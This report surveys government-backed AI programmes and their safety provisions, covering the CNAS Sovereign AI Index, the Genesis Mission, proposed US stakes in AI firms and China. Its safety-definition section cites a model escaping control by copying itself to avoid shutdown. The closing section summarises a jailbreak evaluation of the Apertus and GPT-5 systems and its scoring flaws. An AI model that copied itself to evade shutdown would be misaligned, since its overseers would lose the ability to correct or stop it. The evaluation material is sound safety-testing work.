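# Government-backed AI development and the place of safety in national AI agendas

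## What counts as government-backed AI, a national AI agenda and a safety provision?

The development of artificial intelligence (AI) is government-backed when a state funds, directs, owns or runs it. Private companies still lead the field. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a survey by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, American and Chinese companies have developed virtually all of the world's top-ranked models. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, however, governments have put public money into data centres, national datasets and models of their own, and many publish strategies setting out what they want from AI. Whether governments can be said to neglect safety or attend to it depends on what counts as a government-backed programme, a national agenda and a safety provision.

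The safety provisions a sensible government would demand also depend on the kind of AI, and would differ a good deal between a farming chatbot and a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them. Few state programmes work on any of these. Only a handful of countries have the computing power, data, talent and capital for competitive frontier models, CNAS notes, and most others take a model that a company has released for anyone to modify and train it further on local text.

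### Degrees of state involvement

A government-backed programme is an effort to develop AI that a state runs, owns in part, funds or directs. Ministers endorse many projects that they never pay for, so a speech is poor evidence of backing. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) requires both a documented instrument, such as a law, a contract or a grant agreement, and a material contribution, which can be money, land, tax credits or computing time. Where the budget is public, the minimum is low, at $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data. CNAS excludes verbal endorsements and press releases about "strategic partnerships". By August 2026 the index included 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

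That count doesn't cover all government-backed AI. It excludes the United States and China, and it includes only projects that aim at sovereign AI, the usual name for models, data or computing capacity that a state wants under national control. Infrastructure, such as buildings and machines, makes up 59 percent of the projects and models only 32 percent, so the number of sovereign AI projects does not measure how many governments are developing models.

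State involvement ranges from light to heavy. At the light end, a government gives developers money or computing time and leaves the work to them. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI fund offers startups up to 1 million hours each on national supercomputers' graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train AI models), according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. The US International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* records that the fund also offered grants of $1.3 million to $12 million for datasets and automated laboratories in the spring of 2026.

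Procurement gives the state more say, because the buyer writes the specification. Albania's National Agency for Information Society issued a tender worth up to about €2.6 million for AI that would help bring European Union law into Albanian law. In *Sovereign Large Language Models*, Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues (2025) report that Albania plans to develop a language model (a system trained on text to read and produce it) to translate the documents. CNAS excludes subscriptions to commercial chatbots, because a ministry that buys one is only a customer.

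A government can back an AI developer by buying shares in it. The British Business Bank, which the UK government wholly owns, invested $20 million in Ineffable Intelligence, a company that the researcher David Silver launched to develop superintelligence. That was less than 2 percent of the $1.1 billion funding round. The Sovereign AI fund also invested, but the government does not disclose how much. A stake of this size does not necessarily bring much control. Larger stakes may follow elsewhere. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty*, from June 2026, describes reported talks between the Trump administration and OpenAI about a public shareholding, and between a Chinese state fund and the developer DeepSeek. Neither set of talks had yet led to a purchase.

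A government directs private firms when it sets the goal and terms and the firms do the building. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs a project to develop Korean models that are built from scratch and open to commercial use. Through this project, a consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), on chips the company bought itself. This direction is mild, since the ministry works through grants. A government that ordered a company to build or withhold a model would be directing it much more strongly.

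The most direct form of government backing is the state-run laboratory, where a public institution builds the system with its own staff. Clear cases are hard to find, but AI Singapore, a government-funded national programme, comes close. It developed SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asia. In the United States, the Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

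Real programmes mix these forms. Britain's fund gives computing time to some companies and buys shares in others. It has also agreed a right of first refusal on later investment with several recipients of computing time, so a grant can lead to ownership. The form matters for safety because it determines what a government can insist on. A funder can attach conditions to a grant, a buyer can write tests into a contract, and the head of a public laboratory can set the rules, but a small shareholder may have to rely on persuasion.

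### Strategies, laws, orders and budgets

A national AI strategy is a government's official statement of its aims for AI and the measures it plans. In *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank handbook for officials, Bjurman Bergman and Appaya (2025) distinguish strategy from policy and governance, terms that are often used interchangeably. Strategy sets the high-level vision and priorities, policy turns these into specific rules and initiatives, and governance is the means of keeping development and use responsible. They count more than 75 published strategies as of 2025 but do not assume that every country needs one. Some governments include AI in a wider digital plan, and others rely on agency rules, codes of conduct and executive orders, so a country without a strategy may still have a good deal of AI policy.

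The body that writes a national AI strategy varies by country. In Britain it is a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to the policy register of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Egypt's cabinet gave the job to a new National Council for Artificial Intelligence, made up of officials from across government and independent experts. Nigeria drafted its strategy at a four-day workshop of more than 120 people from research, business and civil society. For Türkiye, the OECD lists several public and private bodies, including the president's Digital Transformation Office. Many governments also get help from UNESCO, the United Nations Development Programme or the World Bank, Bjurman Bergman and Appaya write. Because a strategy often has many contributors, some of them foreign, it may not reflect the considered view of a head of government.

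A strategy alone is not binding outside government, and often not within it, while a law binds the people and companies it covers until a legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. For example, California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

In the United States, an executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it just as easily. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists an order of 23 January 2025 that rescinded earlier AI directives. Six months later the White House issued a strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, together with three executive orders on data centres, exports and government procurement, directing agencies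 to act on some of the plan's aims.

In an audit covering several countries, published by the National Audit Office of Lithuania, the auditors call funding "a decisive test of seriousness". But announced sums may not be committed. Britain's fund intends to launch a further programme of up to $215 million, but only "subject to future approvals", according to the International Trade Administration. The investment totals in the CNAS index have the same problem on a larger scale, because governments' own papers do not consistently separate intentions from signed contracts or money already spent.

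A national AI agenda is the strategy plus the orders, budgets, laws and speeches that carry it out or change it. The distinction matters for research because most comparative studies cover only strategies. Their usual method is content analysis, in which researchers code texts by fixed rules to count and compare themes. In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers used a computer-scored version of this method to rate the latest strategies of 56 countries on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate.

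That study shows two limits of the method. First, the count covers only the themes the researcher chose in advance. Safety is not among the eight, so a strategy with a long passage on dangerous models and a strategy with none could get similar results. Second, the result depends on which document is chosen. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 Action Plan to represent the United States, and they point out that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country in a different place on their map.

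### Two meanings of safety

Catastrophe-focused safety means preventing very large harms from advanced AI, including loss of human control and human extinction. Standard examples are a model that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen and a model that escapes human control, perhaps by copying itself to computers where its developers can't shut it down. The most extreme risks are existential, meaning they threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed millions would be catastrophic but not existential.

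Fairness-focused safety means preventing bias, discrimination and exclusion in AI systems already in use. For example, a welfare office might screen benefit applications with software that wrongly rejects people from one ethnic group far more often than others. Even a simple system that remains under human control can cause this harm, which can continue for years before anyone compares the error rates.

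Many concerns fall between the two. Misuse ranges from petty fraud with a cloned voice to the creation of a pathogen, so where it belongs depends on the scale of the harm. Cybersecurity covers the theft of both hospital records and frontier models. Reliability, meaning that a system works under ordinary and unusual conditions, matters for driverless cars and for power grid software. When officials write "safe and trustworthy AI", they may mean any of these, and only the measures attached to the phrase make clear which. People disagree about whether the word "safety" should cover all of this.

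An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Both institutes have since dropped the word "safety" from their names (Britain's is now the AI Security Institute), so a search for that word alone would miss them.

### A test for safety provisions

A safety provision is a concrete requirement or resource meant to prevent harm. General commitments to "responsible" or "human-centred" AI do not count, because a developer could ignore them without breaking any rule. A programme has safety provisions if it does the following five things.

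1. It requires testing. Someone has to examine the system for dangerous abilities or unfair errors before release, and the rule must oblige them to do so.
2. It sets a threshold that stops work. This is a test result, fixed beforehand, at which training or release must halt: for instance, that the model gives a novice usable help with a pathogen.
3. It names someone with the power to stop it. Without such a person the threshold can pass unnoticed, or a committee can argue over it until the release date.
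4. It allows outside checks. Auditors, independent researchers or an AI safety institute get enough access to find what the developer missed or preferred not to see.
5. It funds safety work, with staff and computing time of its own.

A programme that meets two or three of these conditions has partial provisions, and knowing which ones it meets is more useful than a score. The test works for either meaning of safety. For the benefits software, the office would compare error rates across ethnic groups before launch and set the gap at which it would suspend the system. It would also authorise a named official to suspend it, open the records to an outside auditor and pay for the staff to do this work. A programme can pass in one sense and fail in the other. For example, an agency may check its welfare software carefully for bias but have no plan for a model that could assist a bioterrorist.

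Evidence for each condition can come from a document, a programme's rules or a government's practice, and people often mistake a gap in one for a gap in another. For example, neither the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* nor the bank's own release on the British investment in Ineffable Intelligence contains the word "safety", although the company's stated goal is superintelligence. The programme may still have a safety provision, because the conditions of such an investment are set out in agreements between the company and its shareholders, which the public does not normally see. The British government also works on safety through its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models from private developers.

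Each finding needs different evidence. Reading a document is enough to show that it does not mention safety. Showing that a programme has no safety provisions requires seeing its grant conditions, contracts or internal procedures, and where these are secret, outsiders do not know whether it has any. The claim that a government does nothing about safety is the hardest to support, because it requires checking all its agencies.

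It is also a mistake to treat a strategy's promise of testing as proof that testing happens. Stanford HAI warns that its map of national strategies captures what governments have published, not how well they have carried it out, so readers should take the data as "policy intent rather than actual progress".

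## Are governments building advanced AI, and how do they compete with private developers?

Governments back many AI projects, but private companies build nearly all of the most capable models. According to CNAS, about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China, and in both countries companies build the models. Even the main American programme, the Genesis Mission, gets its most capable models from industry.

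### The Sovereign AI Index

When CNAS published the index in April 2026, it listed 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, and the August update lists 184. Most of the increase is new activity, since governments started 41 projects in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024. CNAS had found only one for January 2023.

CNAS counts a project only if it has public support and an explicit national purpose, such as security, economic strength or the protection of a language. The project must also specifically involve AI computing, models or data, so a general plan to put public services online doesn't qualify. Computing hardware must be in the country or its region, but a government may use public money to train a model elsewhere. The count starts in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and an older supercomputer qualifies only if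 it has had an AI upgrade or new investment since then. CNAS excludes most research grants. It also grades its evidence and drops any project that is documented mainly by media reports or lacks important details.

The total counts every project once, so it is a reasonable measure of how many commitments governments have made but a poor measure of how much computing capacity they have. Abu Dhabi's government cloud, with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia processors, counts the same as a $4.2 million computing facility at the University of Cape Town. A project with a signed memorandum but no tender counts as much as a working supercomputer.

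Investment is concentrated in far fewer countries than projects are. More than 80 percent of the disclosed money is in the Middle East and East Asia, and almost two-thirds is in just two countries, Japan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Countries below the ten largest spenders rarely disclose more than a few hundred million dollars in total. Forty percent of the countries in the index back only one project each. Only a few places, including India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan, have working programmes in all three of computing, models and data.

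Computing infrastructure made up 80 percent of the new projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62 percent in the previous six months. Data projects, such as national training datasets, are only 9 percent of the index and 5 percent of the new projects.

The first version of the index had 50 language model projects. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by one of the index's authors under the name consensusdrift, found that 40 of them disclose how they built their models. Seventeen trained a model from scratch, 19 adapted an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters a company publishes for others to run and modify) and four did both. Of the 23 projects that adapted a model, 14 used Meta's Llama, seven used models from the French company Mistral, six used Google's Gemma and five used the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen. Several used more than one.

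Those proportions are changing. Before 2025 only one project, Singapore's SEA-LION, used Qwen, and during 2025 one more adopted it each quarter. By mid-2026 six countries were using Chinese models in their projects. More governments are also training models from scratch, because they worry that a foreign supplier might cut them off. CNAS counted 21 such projects in June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024. That is between a third and two-fifths of all model projects, depending on which CNAS figures are used.

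### Public and private models compared

CNAS judges that all the state-backed models trained from scratch are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Parameter count is a crude measure of ability, but a 40-fold gap probably reflects a real difference in ability.

South Korea's A.X K1 is larger than most, and its index entry has enough detail for an estimate of the computing behind it. The model uses only 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters for any one token (a word or part of a word), a common way to make a large model cheaper to run. The consortium trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which gives:

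6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a fifth of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. By most estimates, private developers had passed that level by 2023.

The training run was also cheap by the standards of frontier developers. The consortium used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 processors for about 73 days, or at most 2.7 million processor-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per processor-hour, that would cost roughly $8 million. The whole project must have cost much more, because this figure leaves out staff, data and failed experiments. Neither the ministry nor SK Telecom has disclosed the total.

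Private developers can raise far more money for AI than most governments. Ineffable Intelligence's $1.1 billion funding round exceeded what most governments in the index have disclosed for all their projects combined. OpenAI had a valuation of about $850 billion in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). A valuation that high lets a company raise sums that few finance ministries could match for one technology, though it is not itself a budget.

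Money does not fully explain the gap, though. The UAE is one of the two largest disclosed investors, and a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, the Technology Innovation Institute, trained the 180-billion-parameter Falcon 180B from scratch in 2023. Yet when the Emirati company G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi built K2-Think, a prominent reasoning model released in September 2025, they started from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Building on an existing model is a quicker way to get a good one than training from scratch.

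A weaker model may still be the right choice for a particular job. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout, though this is a modest achievement because Llama Scout dates from 2025 and was never Meta's strongest model. But Ticino wanted a translator it could run under its own control, which ruled out a frontier model on a foreign company's servers.

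### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, comparing its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The order requires a shared research platform, not a secret state laboratory racing to build a single machine. The Department of Energy must connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools so that researchers can train "scientific foundation models", which are broad models for fields such as chemistry or biology, and create AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research.

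The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. It provided no money, and several of its instructions apply only "subject to available appropriations". Its security clauses mostly cover protecting data and vetting users.

The Department of Energy first awarded $320 million for the Genesis Mission, some of it for a cloud service to host models and data and for a consortium to build models (insideHPC, *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science*, 2025). In July 2026, the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). More than 15 agencies are taking part, including the health department, NASA and what the administration calls the Department of War. Their challenges range from childhood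 cancer and the electricity grid to the design of nuclear weapon components.

The $5 billion figure warrants some caution because the agencies are contributing datasets and facilities as well as grants, and the White House gave no breakdown by agency or year. Funding for competitive research awards was much smaller, at $293 million in July, according to MeriTalk. Some of the money may also come out of funding for other science, though Darío Gil, who directs the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

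Universities lead 168 of the first 278 Genesis Mission projects, national laboratories lead 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to deliver nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply. Selected projects still had to negotiate their funding, and the department kept the right to withdraw. By October, the first-year total had reached 297 projects.

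Companies matter more than their 19 projects suggest, since 157 of them take part in some role. In December 2025 the government signed memorandums with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). The memorandums are expressions of interest and commit the parties to little. More substantial support followed in July 2026, when the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million from members of the mission's consortium, including computing credits, access to models and direct funding.

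The Genesis Mission aims to develop AI for science, and its public documents do not include a plan to build a frontier model. The Department of Energy's fact sheet *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes agents "built atop the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry". Government scientists adapt those models and train specialised ones for physics, materials and biology. The mission also relies on a private developer for its own open-weight model, Genesis-Science-1, which the Department of Energy (2026) announced in August. The start-up Arcee AI leads its development and national laboratories provide scientific material, according to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). Another start-up, Reflection AI, is to provide models to the laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

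Some official language suggests otherwise. In October the department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for Science", but the projects described in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) include a simulation of a fusion device, enzyme design and software to run particle accelerators. None of these requires superintelligence in the usual sense, so officials seem to be using the term to mean advanced AI. The models consortium's stated job includes "self-improving AI models", which is a more serious reason for doubt. The department also has large supercomputers and could change course, but for now it would start well behind the companies whose models it uses.

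### How states and companies depend on each other

Governments depend on companies most heavily for chips. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. The American government depends on chip companies too, and is planning new supercomputers with AMD, Oracle and Nvidia, according to the Department of Energy (2026). A country that builds a national data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies will usually still fill it with American hardware. It must also compete with those companies for chips, whose production CNAS describes as a binding constraint on new AI computing in 2026.

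Competition for staff is harder to measure. Governments partly make up for a shortage of experts by drawing on people from outside government. South Korea's consortium includes two leading universities, and the Genesis order provides for fellowships and apprenticeships at national laboratories. Private developers can still hire the best of these people afterwards.

Governments' greatest advantage over private developers is their data. The US government holds what the Genesis order calls the world's largest collection of scientific datasets. NASA has more than 150 petabytes of observations, and the Department of Veterans Affairs has veterans' health records and genetic data. No company could easily collect the equivalent. Given this advantage, it is surprising that so few sovereign AI projects focus on data, although organising old records across several ministries is slow and a new data centre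 attracts more publicity.

Subsidies usually go from the state to companies, as with Britain's free computing time, but in the Genesis Mission companies also give the state credits and model access. Researchers who build their methods around one company's model have a reason to keep paying for it later, which is probably part of the appeal for the companies, though the department does not describe it that way.

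Governments can influence AI developers as large customers. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted military access to its Claude model, the administration told federal agencies to stop using it, and OpenAI signed its own deal with the department, according to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*. Anthropic kept developing models after losing the contract, but the loss showed other suppliers that a refusal could lose them government business. Outside the US, Chatham House reports, mistrust of rules such as the CLOUD Act is pushing governments towards domestic computing and open models. That 2018 American law lets US authorities demand data that American companies store in other countries.

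Regulation is the one tool governments have that companies don't. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the Trump administration's request. Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models after the government ordered it to keep the technology from foreign nationals, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. The government soon lifted its restrictions on Anthropic, but the episode showed that a state can hold back a frontier model without owning a stake in the developer or helping to build the model.

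It also showed foreign governments that Washington could cut off a service they relied on. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about critical AI infrastructure. By that standard, a country may be better off with a modest model on its own machines than a better one that a foreign official can switch off. Open-weight models offer some protection, because nobody can easily take back a copy that a ministry has already downloaded, but the ministry has no right to the next version. consensusdrift notes that Meta has said its Muse Spark model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", and that Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach. Governments that built on Llama or Qwen may have to find another supplier or train their own models.

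### China's mix of state and private money

The CNAS index does not cover China, so there is no comparable count of Chinese projects, and one would be difficult to make. China's best-known models come from companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, but national funds, city governments and state-owned firms also invest in the industry, often in the same businesses as private investors.

The largest sums go to hardware. The third phase of the national chip fund, which the finance ministry and the big state banks set up in 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Cities invest directly in AI developers. In March 2025 the Beijing developer Zhipu AI raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included a Hangzhou city fund. It then raised another 500 million from a group owned by the city of Zhuhai. The Wire China reported that a state fund was also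 in talks to invest in DeepSeek, the country's most famous AI company.

District governments also support AI development. In March 2026, Shenzhen's Longgang district offered subsidies of up to 2 million yuan for work on OpenClaw, a platform for AI agents, and equity investments of 10 million yuan for early-stage projects, according to Sovereign Fields, an unsigned online tracker. The tracker is not strong evidence for the exact amounts, but it is well established that local governments compete to attract technology firms.

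A developer with shareholders like these, such as Zhipu, is plainly government-backed, but its ownership does not show who directs it. A city that buys shares to attract jobs and tax revenue has different aims from a ministry that wants military technology. The Chinese state can also instruct companies in which it owns no shares, through licences, regulators and the Communist Party. Classifying Chinese developers as public or private by shareholding alone would therefore miss much of the state's control and overstate it in some firms where a city is a passive investor.

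State and commercial interests also mix abroad. The Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical support to Kazakhstan's national model, AlemLLM. A foreign government that accepts such help may not know whether it is dealing with a business looking for customers, a state looking for influence, or both.

### Proposals for US government stakes

American practice has moved closer to China's. The federal government now owns shares in chipmakers, mining companies and quantum computing firms, often in return for money that Congress or earlier officials had meant to give without taking ownership, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). It owns 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, Tom's Hardware reports. In 2026 the administration considered taking shares in AI developers too.

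The idea of government stakes in AI companies came partly from the industry. OpenAI first pitched it in 2025, according to Semafor's *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies*. On 5 June 2026, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). In early July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 percent of the company. At OpenAI's June valuation, that stake would be worth about $42 billion, more than eight times the federal commitments to the Genesis Mission.

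Supporters wanted the public to share in AI's profits but disagreed about how. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured putting the shares into Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would place 50 percent of AI companies' voting shares in a public fund. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion and expected it to pay every American $1,000 a year. Holding half the votes would also let the government block most company decisions, whereas a 5 percent stake would make it only a minor investor.

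David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Other critics worried about trust abroad. Washington has long argued that the Chinese company Huawei is too close to its government, and Quartz points out that allies might raise the same concern about an American developer with a federal shareholder.

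The scheme's main safety problem is the conflict of interest. If the government held a stake in OpenAI, the officials who asked the company to delay GPT-5.6 would be deciding whether to hold back a product whose sales raised the value of the government's shares. Axios makes this point about OpenAI, and it would apply to any developer in the scheme. A small stake held by an independent fund might reduce the problem but would not remove it, because the Treasury would still gain from the sales.

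As of early July 2026, no stake had changed hands. The talks over a 5 percent stake in OpenAI were still very preliminary. OpenAI wanted all the leading developers to join, but none of the others had signalled that they would. Anthropic was not discussing a stake with the administration, according to Quartz (2026), and Semafor found executives at Microsoft and Meta unenthusiastic about the idea. No one had settled how a company could legally transfer shares to the government.

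### Rivals, customers or sponsors

Most governments are best described as sponsors of private AI developers. They pay for computing, data and research that the developers use, and sometimes take shares in return. They are also customers, because they need private companies' chips and models for almost everything they build themselves. The United States is an unusual sponsor because companies also contribute to its main programme, and because it can delay their products.

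Government models compete with private ones mostly where a frontier model is unnecessary or unwelcome, such as in confidential translation in Ticino or work in Southeast Asian languages. No government outside China and the United States has a model that competes at the frontier, and in those two countries the leading models belong to companies. Government and private development are hardest to separate in China, where the state funds and instructs developers and so may not need a laboratory of its own. The safety of the most advanced government-backed AI therefore depends more on what governments demand from the companies they support than on how ministries run their own projects.

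## What safety provisions do government-backed programmes have?

The best-documented government-backed programmes fall well short of the five conditions set out above: required testing, a threshold that stops work, a person with the power to stop it, outside checks and funding for safety work. Their public documents give far more space to protecting data and equipment than to these conditions. Leading private developers have published more on safety, although outside experts grade them poorly too. In some government programmes, the main limits on a model are those its private supplier built in. The Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over such limits in 2026.

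### Surveys of AGI projects in 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, made the first systematic comparison of AGI projects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects trying to build AGI, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72. Most of the growth came from a wider search, since 24 of the 39 newly listed projects were already running in 2017.

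The researchers searched project websites, papers, news articles and databases of companies and code, mostly in English, and sorted each project into fixed categories. On safety, a project was "active" if it had dedicated efforts on the risks of AGI, "moderate" if it acknowledged the risks without working on them, and "dismissive" if it called the concerns misguided. In 2020, 18 projects were active, 12 were moderate and four were dismissive. The public sources were not enough to classify the other 38.

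Only a quarter of the projects had visible safety work. Fitzgerald and colleagues concede that some projects that published nothing about safety may still have paid attention to it. But the "active" category is lenient, since a project could qualify with a little safety research and no rule that would ever delay a release.

According to both surveys, corporate projects tended to state humanitarian goals and engage with safety, while academic projects tended to pursue knowledge for its own sake and neglect safety. Many of the academic projects had money from American military research agencies such as DARPA. The contrast is weaker in the 2020 numbers than in the summary. Of the 42 purely corporate projects, 19 were active or moderate on safety (45 percent), against five of the 13 purely academic ones (38 percent). The difference would have disappeared if one more of the academic projects had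 been active or moderate.

Military funding did not seem to come with much military direction either. Nine projects had military connections, mostly grants for basic research, and eight of them had stated intellectual goals. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that no military was openly pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though they did not try to assess secret programmes.

The survey also found no large government project. Two small or medium-sized projects belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a third was partly based at a French public institute. But the survey classified projects by the institution that housed them, not by who funded them, so it counted the EU-funded Human Brain Project as academic, along with Blue Brain, a Swiss project that also received government money. Those two were among the four largest projects on the list, with DeepMind and OpenAI. By the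 definition used here, governments were already backing half of the largest AGI projects in 2020, although the money was meant for medicine and brain research.

The 2020 survey left out work on deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models, unless a project named AGI as its goal. Many of the projects it covered were small efforts built on other techniques. Governments have since become large funders and buyers of language models. The surveys are therefore a poor guide to present practice, but they suggest that before governments took much interest in the field, neglect of safety was common across it.

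### Security clauses in the Genesis Mission

The executive order behind the Genesis Mission, the multibillion-dollar American AI-for-science programme, sets many security rules. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, requires the Energy Secretary to run the shared platform to federal standards for classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. Outside collaborators must comply with privacy and export-control rules, and anyone who wants access must pass "the highest standards of vetting".

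These clauses protect secrets, which also prevents some harm. For example, they can help prevent a thief from gaining access to a biology model and using it to design a pathogen. They do much less to stop a model from giving dangerous help to a vetted user, or an AI agent from making a serious mistake with laboratory equipment.

That gap matters because the planned automation goes beyond software agents. The order gave the Secretary 240 days to review robotic laboratories that could carry out AI-directed experiments, and its priority fields include biotechnology and nuclear energy. The review must cover "related technical and operational standards needed". This is the closest the order comes to a rule for how the AI itself should behave, but it does not specify what the standards should contain.

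Judged on the order alone, the mission meets none of the five conditions. The order requires no tests for dangerous abilities and specifies no result that would halt training or release. The Secretary could presumably suspend any part of the platform, but nothing in the order obliges him to do so on safety grounds. The order also does not provide for outside audits or money for safety research. An annual report to the president, first due by 24 November 2026, must cover six topics, including the platform's status, scientific results and partnerships with companies, but not accidents or model risks.

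An executive order is only one source of safety provisions. National laboratories have long had rules for handling nuclear material and dangerous pathogens, and those rules apply whether a person or an AI system proposed the experiment. Grant agreements may add further conditions. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), a public overview that the department updated in September 2026, covers the scientific challenges, the platform, partners and funding but does not mention safety. However, a public web page is weak evidence about practice inside a laboratory.

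Some of the mission's safety provisions also come from industry. When government scientists build an agent on a company's frontier model, they get whatever testing and safeguards the company applied. The specialised models they train themselves in biology or materials science don't come with these protections. Those models are less capable in general, but a biology model could still be dangerous in its own field, so government-required testing would add most for these models.

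### Safety tests of sovereign models

There is some evidence of how sovereign language models behave, which is more useful than a policy document. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a dataset to test whether such models suit their users' culture and whether they are safe and technically robust. They found that the models play a meaningful role in supporting languages with little digital text, but do not always serve their target users as well as supporters claim. They also warn that pursuing this untested claim can lead developers to underestimate safety. For instance, a ministry that judges its model on national history and idiom may never test whether it will explain how to make a bomb.

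The UN International Computing Centre (UNICC) published a much more detailed test in July 2026. It had built a system on Apertus, the Swiss model, to answer questions about World Bank documents. Retrieval software first finds relevant passages, and the model then writes an answer from them. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes how UNICC and the Swiss university EPFL tested the system before its public release. For comparison, they put OpenAI's GPT-5 inside the same retrieval software and gave both systems the same prompts.

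They began with jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce content its safety training should prevent. They used 733 harmful requests from three public benchmarks: 320 from HarmBench, 313 from StrongREJECT and 100 from JailbreakBench. The table gives the share of requests on which each system failed.

| Benchmark and judge | Apertus system | GPT-5 system |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, official classifier | 2.19% | 0% |
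| HarmBench, second AI judge | 12.81% | 0.31% |
| StrongREJECT | 5.43% | 1.92% |
| JailbreakBench | 0% | 0% |

The audit's abstract uses the lower HarmBench figure, 2.19 percent, but the higher one is more believable. The official classifier returned errors on 47.5 percent of Apertus's answers because they were too long for it. The lower figure is seven failures out of all 320 requests, so the audit seems to have counted the answers that caused errors as safe. The second judge counted 41 failures for Apertus and one for GPT-5.

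GPT-5's StrongREJECT result is also flawed. The system returned an empty answer to 28.8 percent of the requests, and the judge counted these as refusals. Empty answers are harmless, but counting them as refusals makes the system look better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones than it is.

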